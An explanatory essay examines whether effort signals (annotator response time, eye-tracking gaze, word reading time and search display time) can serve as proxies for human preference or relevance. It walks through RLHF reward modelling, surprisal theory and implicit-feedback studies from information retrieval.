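# When measures of human effort are mistaken for measures of human endorsement

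## Effort, endorsement and the data that train AI models

Most AI chatbots learn part of their behaviour from human feedback. Developers pay people, called annotators, to read a model's answers and pick the better ones. The software that collects their picks can also log how long each one took. A log entry of 90 seconds could mean that the answer was excellent and the annotator read it twice, that it was badly written and half its sentences needed rereading, that it was long, or that the phone rang.

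An effort signal is a record of time or mental work, such as reading time, response time or the length of a session in an app. Endorsement is a person's judgement that something is better, relevant, important or worth having. Researchers and companies have used effort signals as evidence of what people prefer or find important. Effort and endorsement sometimes go together, since people linger over things they like, but it is hard to know when they do.

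### Constructs, proxies and confounders

Social scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary into computer science. A construct is the property that somebody wants to measure. Many constructs, such as socioeconomic status, cannot be observed directly, so researchers use a proxy, something observable that stands in for the construct. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but using it assumes that a person's status equals their income, which is false for an artist with a large inheritance and few sales.

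Endorsement is a construct, and reading time is at best a proxy for it. (So is the annotator's click on "A is better", though the click at least answers a question about the right thing.)

A bad proxy can do damage, as in the American healthcare programmes that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. These programmes give extra resources to patients with complex health problems. They aim to select the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the statistical models they use predict the cost of care instead. Cost depends on access to care as well as health. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, and in one model that researchers audited, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Given the health disparities in the United States, one might have expected the opposite pattern.

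A confounder affects both an effort signal, such as reading time, and the reader's judgement, and so makes them correlate. Text length is the obvious candidate, because long answers take longer to read and annotators tend to favour them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data. Reading time will therefore correlate with preference even if nobody lingers over sentences they like. Bad writing is also a confounder, but it pushes the correlation in the opposite direction, because it slows reading and lowers the reader's opinion of the text.

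Interruptions such as the phone call are a milder problem than length and difficulty. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with body height. If you measure someone many times with an unbiased ruler, the errors average out. Heights reported on dating websites remain too high on average, because men and women both add a little and men add more. With enough annotators, the effects of interruptions mostly average out too, unless interruptions happen more often on dull answers, which is possible. Length and difficulty introduce a consistent bias, as self-reporting does on dating websites, so collecting more of the same data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

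### Required and chosen effort

Some effort shows that a person values something. Someone who queues for an hour, and could leave at any point, evidently prefers what they are queuing for to other uses of that hour. But someone who needs an hour to decode a tenancy contract because of how it is drafted would need that hour whether the terms were generous or terrible.

The contract reader's hour is required effort, which the material or the task demands whatever the person thinks of it. The hour in the queue is chosen effort, which the person could have withheld at no loss. Only chosen effort can work like a price. An observer can learn something about a buyer from the price they paid because the buyer could have kept the money. Similarly, someone who freely gives up an hour must expect to get at least an hour's worth back. The contract reader could have kept the hour only by signing without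 reading.

The words "at no loss" are important in that definition. When a chatbot user types a fifth message because the first four answers missed the point, the effort is required, because leaving would mean going without the answer. A long conversation like this can still look like the queue, since the user can close the window at any moment.

Most of an annotator's effort is required, because the job is to read both answers before choosing. Some may be voluntary, such as rereading a good paragraph after deciding. If an annotator spends 75 of 90 seconds getting through the text and 15 returning to it for pleasure, only the 15 are evidence that they valued it, but the log records only the total. Extra time also loses money for an annotator paid a fixed fee per task but not for one paid by the hour, so even voluntary rereading by an hourly annotator is weak evidence of value.

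Chosen effort is also an awkward unit of measurement, since an hour is worth more to one person than to another. Economists usually prefer money. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to swap one chatbot answer for a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Five dollars is five times one dollar on any question, and the researchers could rescale each annotator's figures to compare people. But the payments were hypothetical, so the figures are statements of endorsement expressed in dollars, and don't show what annotators would actually give up.

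### How preference data train a model

The standard way of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which was preferred. To learn from such pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a numerical score *r* and the chance that a person picks response A over response B depends on the gap between the scores:

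P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the gap is 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so people should pick A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95, and no gap gives 0.5. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap the same, so the prediction doesn't change.

Developers don't know the scores in advance, so they train a second model, the reward model, to supply them. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that lets it take in a prompt and a response and output a single number. For each preference pair, the training procedure calculates the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's actual pick, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training then adjusts the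 reward model slightly to reduce the penalty.

After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score responses that no human has read. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Measurement mistakes matter so much here because the chatbot learns from these scores. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to text that is slow to read, the chatbot will learn to write that way.

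*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In place of the reward, DPO uses how much more likely the chatbot is than a reference model to write a given response. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that this relative likelihood carries the same information about reward differences.

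Preference training is now one of several stages in training a model. In Lambert's account of current practice, developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then train it on preferences, then run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. For several recent models, developers have added a step that merges specialist models into one.

Not all preference pairs come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, made 125,000 of their pairs by treating a large model's response as preferred and a very small model's response as rejected. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. Such pairs have no reading times because no person read them. Effort signals are available where people still judge responses, and in records of ordinary users'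 behavior.

### Why developers want more than the label

Money is part of the reason to collect timings along with preference labels. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for an AI model's judgement. Frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they have good reason to get more information from each label, and timings cost almost nothing to record.

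Users rarely say what they think of a chatbot's answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify users' follow-up messages in 10,000 exchanges from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82% of the messages contained no explicit feedback on the previous answer, 17% gave negative feedback, often by pointing out an error, and 1% gave positive feedback. Developers who want to know what users liked therefore have very little evidence unless they can infer approval from behaviour.

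A binary choice doesn't show preference strength, meaning how much better a person finds one option than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The choices alone don't show which preference is stronger. This matters when a model has to trade one improvement against another. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers. In the first, the worse answer has a spelling mistake that the better one lacks. In the second, the worse answer gives dangerous health advice and the better one gives accurate information. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

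In principle, choice frequencies give some information about strength under that model. If people pick A 75% of the time, for example, the score gap must be about 1.1. But datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. As the spelling example shows, a frequency may also measure how obvious a difference is, even if the difference is trivial.

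Developers could ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another. Many annotation forms do, with a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard the strength ratings before training and keep only which response was preferred. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 did use the ratings, but the Llama 3 team stopped after seeing diminishing improvements. Whitfill and Slocum had more success with their dollar figures. Reward estimates trained on those figures had a 56% smaller squared error in predicting held-out willingness to pay than estimates from plain choices, and annotating took only about 6 to 10% longer. People can therefore report the strength of their preferences in little extra time, which somewhat weakens the case for guessing it from how long they take to choose.

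Developers also want to know which labels to trust. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same label can come from a confident decision or a guess. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels reflect no preference at all, because people asked for an opinion will often produce one on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

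A second signal that could sort firm judgements from improvised ones would be very useful. However, an effort signal is most attractive where the labels are weak, and it is hardest to check there because one would normally check it against the labels.

### Where an effort signal can enter

Reward models can be trained on signals of user effort instead of human labels. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) used conversation length as one such signal, reasoning that a user who finds a response interesting will keep talking. Peng and colleagues similarly count an engaged follow-up question as a positive judgment of the previous answer. The reasoning is plausible for some conversations, but a follow-up question can also mean that the answer was unclear.

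A mistake does the most harm when the signal is used to train the reward model, because the signal then defines what counts as good. If unhelpful answers make some conversations longer, the reward model will learn to score some unhelpful answers highly, and there will be no human choices between answers to contradict those scores. Lambert warns about developers adopting such proxies, including page view time, without asking how the measurement interacts with the setting it comes from.

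A developer can instead keep the human label and use effort to weight it. The person's choice still determines which response is labeled better, and the effort signal determines how much that choice counts. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a method that can use response time as the signal. It sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to produce larger score gaps for those answered faster. Strictly, this ranks the labels instead of multiplying them by a weight, but it serves the same purpose. The idea has roots in psychology, including the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when one option is clearly better.

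Here, a long decision is treated as a sign of a weak preference, whereas a long conversation was treated as a good sign. Because some annotators are simply slow and some tasks are complex, Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within groups, such as the decisions of a single annotator.

The weight given to a comparison can change training considerably. Llama 2's developers built preference strength into the penalty by subtracting a margin from the score gap. If the annotator picked A in the earlier pair, where the gap is 1, the penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3. The larger penalty pushes the two scores much further apart in training. If a developer set that margin from response time, and the annotator had been quick only because both texts were short, the reward model would learn a strong preference that nobody had. It would still learn which text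 the annotator preferred, which is not guaranteed when time replaces the label.

The last option is to give the reward model the signal as an input feature, alongside the text. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) introduced GazeReward, which does this with eye-tracking features such as how long a reader's eyes rest on each word. A model predicts these values because real recordings are expensive. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes GazeReward's training objective as the usual one for preference pairs, so human choices, or whatever other labels the dataset has, still determine which response counts as better.

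That makes an input feature the least risky of the three. If readers dwell on confusing words and annotators dislike confusing answers, the reward model can learn to score a response lower when it draws long gazes, or it can learn to give gaze no weight. But the same flexibility makes a good result hard to interpret. If adding gaze features helps a reward model predict human picks more accurately, the features may be tracking difficulty or length rather than what readers valued. Further tests are needed to tell these apart, such as rerunning the training with the gaze values shuffled.

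## Reading time: what drives it and how it came to stand for importance

Reading time is probably the effort signal whose causes psychologists understand best. A word's length, its rarity and how hard it was to predict explain a good part of the time people spend on it. None of these properties reflects the reader's opinion of the word. Even so, some researchers who build language models have used reading time to measure which words matter.

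### What an eye-tracker records

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps (saccades) and pauses (fixations). *Eye Movement Patterns in Natural Reading* explains that saccades typically cover seven to nine characters and that readers take in new visual information only during fixations. An eye-tracker logs where each fixation falls and how long it lasts. It also shows when the eyes skip a word or jump back to earlier text (a regression).

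Researchers turn this log into several measures for each word. Suppose a reader's eyes rest on a long surname for 220 milliseconds, pause on another part of it for 180, move on to the next word, and later return to the surname for 150. The first fixation duration is 220 milliseconds. The gaze duration, which covers the time before the eyes first leave the word, is 400. The total reading time is the sum of all the pauses on the surname, 550, and is the only one of these measures that includes the rereading.

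In *CELER*, Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) recorded 365 people reading 156 sentences each from the *Wall Street Journal*. Half of the sentences were the same for everyone, and the rest were chosen at random. The 69 native English speakers skipped 36% of the words. When they looked at a word, their first fixation lasted 212 milliseconds on average and their total reading time was 362 milliseconds. The other 296 participants, who were learning English, had a total reading time of 693 milliseconds per word, nearly twice as long. The learners needed more time because English was harder for them, so most of the extra time was required effort and not a sign that they found the words more important.

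To find out what drives these times, researchers usually fit a regression, a formula that predicts the time on a word from its properties:

time = constant + a × length + b × rarity + c × surprisal

Length is the number of letters. Rarity is the negative logarithm of the word's overall frequency in the language, so unlike surprisal, it doesn't depend on the context. Most researchers also include the properties of the previous word, because readers are often still processing it after their eyes have moved on.

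### Surprisal and the evidence for it

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is after the words that precede it:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Researchers can't observe the probabilities in a reader's head, so they take them from a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word.

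John Hale proposed in 2001 that a word's surprisal determines how much effort it takes to read, and Roger Levy developed the theory in 2008. According to surprisal theory, a reader considers many interpretations of a sentence at once, and each new word changes how likely they are. The theory equates the effort of reading a word with the size of this change. Suppose that 64 interpretations are equally likely and the next word is compatible with only one of them. The probability of that interpretation rises from 1/64 to 1, a change of 6 bits, which is also the word's surprisal.

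If that is right, each extra bit of surprisal should add the same amount of reading time. On a rival account, prediction only lets readers start processing early the words they can guess. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should then take about as long to read as one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, since readers would have guessed neither. Under surprisal theory, the two words differ by 3.3 bits, so their reading times should differ measurably.

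Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy tested the relationship in 2013. They used eye movements from ten readers of English newspaper articles and data from 35 people who pressed a button to reveal each word of a text. Reading time rose roughly linearly, by about 3.75 milliseconds per bit.

Most of the early evidence came from English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used recordings of people reading the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles in eleven languages from five families, with 29 to 54 readers per language. They fitted one regression with only word length and frequency and another that added surprisal, then compared how well each predicted reading times in data not used for fitting. With surprisal from a multilingual model, the regression that included it predicted better in every language. Each additional bit of surprisal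 added between 2 and 4 milliseconds of gaze duration. Regressions that allowed a curved relationship between surprisal and reading time predicted no better than those restricted to a straight line.

*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test. It combined six English datasets, each with between 10 and 178 readers, for more than 2.2 million data points in total. Shain and colleagues used a neural network that could learn almost any relationship between predictability and reading time, and the one it learned was close to a straight line in surprisal. Regressions based on raw probability, as the head-start account requires, predicted reading times significantly worse. However, a curve that steepens for very surprising words fit better in one dataset, and also when surprisal was estimated with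 either of two larger language models. Those two models predicted human reading less well overall than GPT-2, which is much smaller and older.

A few milliseconds per bit is small compared with a fixation of more than 200 milliseconds. The effect on total reading time is larger because people also go back to surprising words. In the CELER data, native speakers' total reading time rose by 6.7 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, 3.2 per bit of rarity and 14.5 per letter. One more letter therefore added about as much time as two more bits of surprisal.

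### Where surprisal falls short

Surprisal doesn't fully explain reading times. The best-known exception is garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader at first. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and then can't make sense of "fell". The sentence means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. Readers slow down there by more than surprisal predicts. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) cites a large-scale benchmark that found no evidence that language-model surprisal explains this kind of difficulty at all. Wang (2024), in *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes*, modelled how people work out the grammar of a sentence and matched human reading times on garden-path sentences more closely than existing computational methods had.

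Timing raises another problem. In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) point out that the brain needs about 50 milliseconds to receive what the eye sees and at least 125 to plan the next eye movement. So unless readers have already recognised a word from the corner of their eye, its properties can affect how long they spend on it only after about 175 milliseconds. Readers must also decide whether to skip a word before looking directly at it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore tested whether readers plan how much time to spend on the next word based on how hard they expect it to be. The next word's expected surprisal helped predict reading times in three of their four datasets, even when the regression already included its actual surprisal.

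Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, found a smaller gap. They predicted reading times better in two of four datasets when they also considered how similar a word was to the words a reader might have expected instead.

These are real problems for the claim that surprisal is the only source of reading difficulty. But they give little support to treating gaze as a sign of importance, because they mostly add other kinds of difficulty, along with some planning that happens before the reader knows what the word is. The first 175 milliseconds, which make up most of an average first fixation, can't reflect the reader's opinion of a word if they can't reflect which word it is.

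### A rare name and the word "not"

The table applies the CELER coefficients for native speakers' total reading time to the middle six words of "Police said Abernathy did not cause the crash." (Berzak and colleagues left the first and last words of each sentence out of their regression.) The letter counts are real, but the rarity and surprisal figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. Both are in bits, the unit that *Eye Movement Traces of Linguistic Knowledge in Native and Non-Native Reading* (Berzak and Levy, 2023) used for these data. The last column gives each word's predicted time compared with the time on "not".

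| Word | Letters | Rarity (bits) | Surprisal (bits) | Predicted time compared with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 4 | 10 | 3 | +34 ms |
| Abernathy | 9 | 21 | 17 | +236 ms |
| did | 3 | 8 | 5 | +27 ms |
| not | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| cause | 5 | 12 | 6 | +75 ms |
| the | 3 | 5 | 1 | −10 ms |

The name "Abernathy" is six letters longer than "not", which adds 87 milliseconds to its reading time. It is also 13 bits rarer, which adds 42 milliseconds, and has 16 more bits of surprisal, which adds 107. Only "the" takes less time to read than "not", which is short, common and easy to predict after "did". But deleting "not" would reverse the meaning of the sentence, which would then say that the police blamed Abernathy for the crash.

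The prediction also applies only when the reader looks at the word, and readers often skip words like "not". *Presenting the Signers' Eye-movements in English Reading (SEER) Corpus* reports that readers were more likely to skip short and common words, and that surprisal also affected skipping. Wilcox and colleagues counted a skipped word as zero milliseconds, so under their convention the word that decides who is to blame would often have a reading time of zero.

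The name is important too, since it identifies the person the police were talking about. But if the name were Smith, with 5 letters, 14 bits of rarity and 10 bits of surprisal, it would serve the same purpose in the sentence, and the extra time would fall from 236 milliseconds to 109. More than half of the time that seemed to show the person's importance was due to the spelling and rarity of the surname.

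A calculation like this gives an average and leaves out the effects of the previous word. Abernathy's lawyer might well go back and stare at "not", and total reading time would include that. An individual reader's gaze can contain some information about what matters to that reader, mixed with a lot of information about the vocabulary.

### From reading time to importance

*Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* (Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2021) explicitly used reading time as a measure of importance. It tested whether people and language models treat the same words in a sentence as important. The human measure was how long readers fixated on each word relative to the others in the sentence. The paper compared this with two model measures: saliency, which is how sensitive the model's output is to each word, and attention, which is the set of weights the model uses to combine information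 from different words. Relative fixation time correlated strongly with saliency and hardly at all with attention.

Saliency is a better candidate than attention for a measure of a language model's processing that resembles human reading. But Hollenstein and Beinborn assumed that relative fixation time shows a word's relative importance to the reader, and a correlation with saliency can't establish that. Saliency measures a word's importance for the model's objective, which in a language model is usually to predict words. A long or rare word might well score highly on both fixation time and saliency without being important to what anyone wanted to learn from the sentence.

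One way to check the assumption is to ask people directly how important words are and see whether their answers depend on the same things as reading times. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) comes fairly close to doing this. Participants saw sentences marked to show how important each word had been to a model, and rated the importance of words. Reading times depend on both word length and word frequency. Length also affected the ratings, although it shouldn't have, but frequency had no significant effect in English or in a second experiment in German. So length looks like a confounder, whereas rarity slows readers down without making them rate a word as more important. The comparison is imperfect because participants were supposed to report what mattered to the model, but their comments showed that many mixed in their own view of what mattered.

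Researchers who study how people look at pictures face the same problem. *Maps of Visual Importance* (2017) notes that several influences on fixations may be unrelated to how important a viewer later judges part of a scene to be. Viewers can even fixate on an object without noticing it if it is irrelevant to the task they are doing.

Later work moved from comparing models with readers to training models on gaze. GazeReward, for example, supplies predicted gaze to a reward model. *EyeMulator* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses gaze data for models that write computer code. It draws on recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing Java, and counts how often they fixated on each type of code element, such as a loop or a variable declaration. Loops had 7,876 hits and 4,876 misses, which gives a gaze score of about 0.62.

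Zhang and colleagues then used these scores to decide how much each token, a word-sized piece of code, should count in training. A code model normally learns by predicting the next token, and its penalty for each one is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. (This is the model's own surprisal, so unexpected tokens already have the most influence.) The new method multiplies that penalty by a weight:

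weight = base + 1 / log(frequency + 2) + gaze score

The middle term gives rare code constructs extra weight, whether or not programmers looked at them. With natural logarithms, it is 0.91 for a construct that appears once and 0.14 for one that appears 1,000 times. That difference of 0.77 is larger than the gaze score for loops.

The method also borrows the training objective of direct preference optimisation, which developers normally use with preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues replace the preferred response with a simulated path through the tokens that programmers would probably look at, and the rejected response with the remaining tokens. The objective therefore treats where programmers looked as a preference, even though no programmer said that one set of tokens was better than the other.

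Zhang and colleagues tested six small models on completing code, translating Java into C# and summarising code in English, with either 200 training examples or the full training set. The method beat ordinary training in all 36 combinations. On translation with the full training set, the gains ranged from about 5% to 11%. Some gains on code completion were much larger, with one model going from 74% exact matches to more than 99%. For each combination, the researchers reported the best run that passed their checks on output quality, so the results are somewhat weaker evidence for the method than they appear.

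It is hard to tell from the main comparison why the method works, because the ordinary models lacked the bonus for rare constructs and the additional training objective as well as the gaze scores. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the method's components and concluded that they contributed different useful information, so gaze probably does help. But gaze can help without measuring importance. Programmers look longer at code that is hard to follow, and a model may benefit from extra practice on hard code, as a student does from hard exercises. Whether gaze measures importance or difficulty may not matter to someone who only wants a better code model, but it matters a great deal if the same weights go into a system that learns what people want.

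### How a reader's goal changes reading

A better argument for connecting gaze with importance is that people read differently when they are looking for something. Someone who opens a long article to find out when a museum closes will skim the history of the building, even if the prose is difficult. They could skip any paragraph, so the time they spend reading is partly their choice.

In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) studied 360 native English speakers who read newspaper articles one paragraph at a time and answered a question after each. Half saw the question only after the paragraph, while the other half saw it beforehand and so knew what to look for. Everyone also read two of the articles a second time, with new questions.

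Surprisal still slowed readers in every condition, and its relationship to reading time remained nearly linear. But the effect was smaller when readers knew the question in advance, and smaller again on a second reading than on a first. Surprisal also predicted reading times less well in these cases. Gruteke Klein and colleagues discuss earlier studies which found that people looking for an answer move their eyes differently over the relevant part of a text than over the rest. They suggest that readers may skim some passages because those passages are less relevant to their goals, even if they are no easier to process.

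They also gave the language model the same information as the readers. Adding the question to the model's context did not improve its predictions of reading time. When they added the full paragraph to imitate a second reading, the model could predict the repeated text from its context, so its surprisal fell to almost zero and no longer predicted reading time. Human readers still slowed down at words that had been surprising the first time. A standard surprisal estimate therefore doesn't capture how a goal or a memory affects reading. Subtracting surprisal from gaze data doesn't remove all the difficulty, so researchers can't treat whatever remains as relevance.

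The effect of goals does show that gaze contains information about relevance. The safest way to extract it is to compare how long people with different goals spend on the same words. If readers who want to know who was in a crash spend longer on the name "Abernathy" than readers who want to know which road it closed, the extra time can't be due to the name's length or rarity, which are the same for both groups. Ranking the words within one sentence by raw reading time doesn't rule out those causes.

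The experiment on repeated reading is also evidence against a simple link between reading time and importance. People generally read a text faster the second time because they need less effort to take it in, though its contents may matter to them as much as before.

An annotator comparing two chatbot answers also has a goal, but is less free to skim than the museum visitor and may have a different goal from the user who asked the question. The annotator may give a passage a lot of attention to check it for errors, but the user wouldn't necessarily value that passage.

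### Gaze as a measure of ease

Psycholinguists, by contrast, usually take a longer fixation on a word to mean that the word was harder to recognise and fit into the sentence. *Controlling reading ease with gaze-guided text generation* (Säuberli et al., 2026) applies this interpretation to AI-generated text, using gaze to measure how easy a text is to read.

The two interpretations lead to opposite decisions about the same data. If a long gaze indicates importance, a developer should give "Abernathy" more weight in training. If it indicates difficulty, a developer who wants readable text should prefer a shorter or more familiar word where one will do. The evidence on length, rarity and surprisal mostly supports the second interpretation. But text that is easy to read can still be wrong, and adding a word such as "not" is sometimes necessary to make a sentence true, even though it takes slightly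 longer to read.

In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained language models on reading times, which they treated strictly as a measure of effort. They adjusted three sizes of GPT-2 so that each model's surprisal values would better predict how long people had looked at each word, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Predictions improved on three collections of English eye-tracking data, and the researchers ran experiments with random reading times to check that the improvement was not an accident. As the models became better at predicting reading times, they became worse at predicting the next word and at standard language tasks.

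## Time on a search result as a sign of relevance

Search engines have long been able to use relevance feedback, in which a person marks some results as relevant and the engine uses words from those pages to find more like them. This works in experiments, but Oard and Kim noted in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001) that people who use real search systems rarely mark anything. Researchers therefore turned to implicit feedback, behaviour that a system can record without asking for a judgement. An obvious candidate was display time, the time a document stays open on screen, which, unlike word-level reading time, can be measured without an eye-tracker.

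### Early successes with news and browsing

Morita and Shinoda (1994), in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, objected that information filters gave overloaded readers more work by making them describe their interests. They proposed monitoring readers instead. For six weeks, they studied eight people reading messages on Usenet, a collection of internet discussion groups, and found that readers spent longer on messages they rated as interesting. In a simulation, they treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant. Oard and Kim report that this rule found more of the relevant messages, and let through a smaller share of irrelevant ones, than the readers' own ratings did.

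In *GroupLens*, Konstan, Miller and colleagues (1997) repeated the test in a more natural setting. About 250 volunteers installed modified news-reading software and submitted 47,569 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 over seven weeks. A rating took at most one extra keystroke, but in busy newsgroups people rated as few as 1 or 2% of the articles. Reading times were much easier to collect, and predictions based on them were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings. The relationship between reading time and ratings held regardless of article length.

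Web browsing seemed to work the same way. For *Implicit Interest Indicators* (2001), Claypool, Le and colleagues built a browser that recorded what people did on each page and asked them to rate their interest in it. More than 80 people visited over 2,500 pages. Time on the page and the amount of scrolling both correlated strongly with the ratings, but mouse clicks did not help predict them.

### Seven people for fourteen weeks

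In *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction* (2001), Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin tested whether Morita and Shinoda's finding also applied to search. They used records of six people who had each run six searches on set topics and saved the documents that covered some aspect of the topic. They counted a saved document as relevant, which is imperfect because a relevant document might not be worth saving if it repeated something the searcher had already found. The searchers opened 561 documents and saved 240. They spent an average of 27.6 seconds on the documents they saved and 25.6 seconds on the others. The standard deviation was about 25 seconds, so the two-second difference could easily be chance.

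Kelly and Belkin suspected that the setting partly explained the result. The searchers had limited time and worked on topics that somebody else had chosen, while Usenet readers had picked groups that interested them. In their next study, *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), they followed seven PhD students through a fourteen-week semester of normal online activity, without time limits or assigned topics.

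Each student received a laptop and kept it afterwards as payment. Software on the laptop recorded every application, web address and keystroke. Display time was the gap between opening a page and the student's next action on the computer, so it would include time spent on a phone call while the page was open. Display times for repeat visits in the same week were added together.

Once a week, the students spent up to an hour reviewing a selection of the pages they had visited. They assigned each page to a task from a list they had written themselves, and rated how useful its content was for that task from 1 to 7. They also rated their confidence in that judgement. Pilot interviews had shown that people called a page useful when it had merely led them to a good one, so the students rated usefulness for navigation separately. They rated 4,845 pages in total. Each student had between 6 and 33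 tasks, such as writing a dissertation, checking the weather or buying a mandolin.

The logging software on the laptops repeatedly shut itself down. Kelly and Belkin had a backup record from a server that handled the students' web traffic. Both records were supposed to measure how long each page was displayed, but for the 2,776 pages that had both, the times were almost uncorrelated (0.013). They discarded the server times and kept the laptop times, which made up 58% of the data. A researcher with only the server record could not have noticed the problem.

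Display time had no statistically significant relationship with usefulness for six of the seven students. The exception was the student who kept pages open the longest. Display time differed significantly between tasks for five of the seven. For example, one student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs.

The study doesn't show that time indicates usefulness once one knows the task. Kelly and Belkin checked whether the relationship between time and usefulness varied with the task and found no significant evidence that it did for any student, but they had little chance of finding any. The student with 33 tasks had 231 possible combinations of task and rating, and many of them contained few pages or none. The students had also chosen to open every page they rated, and their average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.1, so there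 were relatively few useless pages for comparison. The study could therefore have missed a modest relationship. But if display time were reliable enough to average across people and tasks, one would expect it to indicate usefulness for more than one student in seven.

Kellar, Watters and colleagues (2004) also examined the role of the task that year, in *Effect of task on time spent reading as an implicit measure of interest*.

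### Thresholds for tasks and for people

Because the students differed so much, Kelly and Belkin recommended that search systems model individual users instead of average ones. White and Kelly tried this with the same seven people's logs in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information on Implicit Feedback Performance* (2006), and it made the search results worse.

The researchers sorted the students' tasks into nine groups, such as academic research, shopping and travel. They counted a page as relevant if it stayed open for at least a threshold, which they set at the median display time in a sample of 412 pages. The simplest version of the system used a threshold of 11 seconds for everyone. Another used a separate threshold for each task group, from 4 seconds for jobs and funding to 29 seconds for teaching. A third used a separate threshold for each person, from 4 to 49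 seconds, and the last used one for each combination of person and task.

When a page passed the threshold, the system picked six words from it and from any pages that had passed earlier, added them to the student's query and searched again. White and Kelly then measured what share of the top ten results the student had rated as useful. The table compares that share with the share for the version that used an 11-second threshold for everyone.

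| Separate threshold for each | After 5 pages | After 10 pages | After 20 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task group | −1% | +35% | +44% |
| Person | +5% | −15% | −20% |
| Person and task group | +10% | +3% | −2% |

Tailoring the threshold to the task helped, and tailoring it to the person hurt. Both effects were statistically significant from ten pages onwards.

One explanation is that a threshold set for each task roughly corrects for the effort the task requires. Ten seconds is a long time to spend on a job advert but a short time for a news story, so a single threshold for both will reject some good adverts and accept some dull stories. A threshold set for each person has the same weakness, because it treats that person's adverts and news stories alike.

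White and Kelly's figures only partly support their suggestion that different people doing the same task behave more alike than one person doing different tasks. When the task was academic research, the median display time was 3 seconds for one student and 34 seconds for two others.

The gains are also less certain than they look in the table. After 20 pages, the averages covered only 11 to 14 search topics, and not exactly the same ones for each version. The usefulness ratings helped determine which words the system added, so the experiment doesn't show how well display time would work without ratings. The students had told the researchers which task each page belonged to, whereas an ordinary search engine would have to infer this.

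### Why news readers and searchers differ

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) summarized the conflicting evidence by type of activity. Reading time indicated interest in news stories and relevance in general web browsing, but not a document's relevance to a search.

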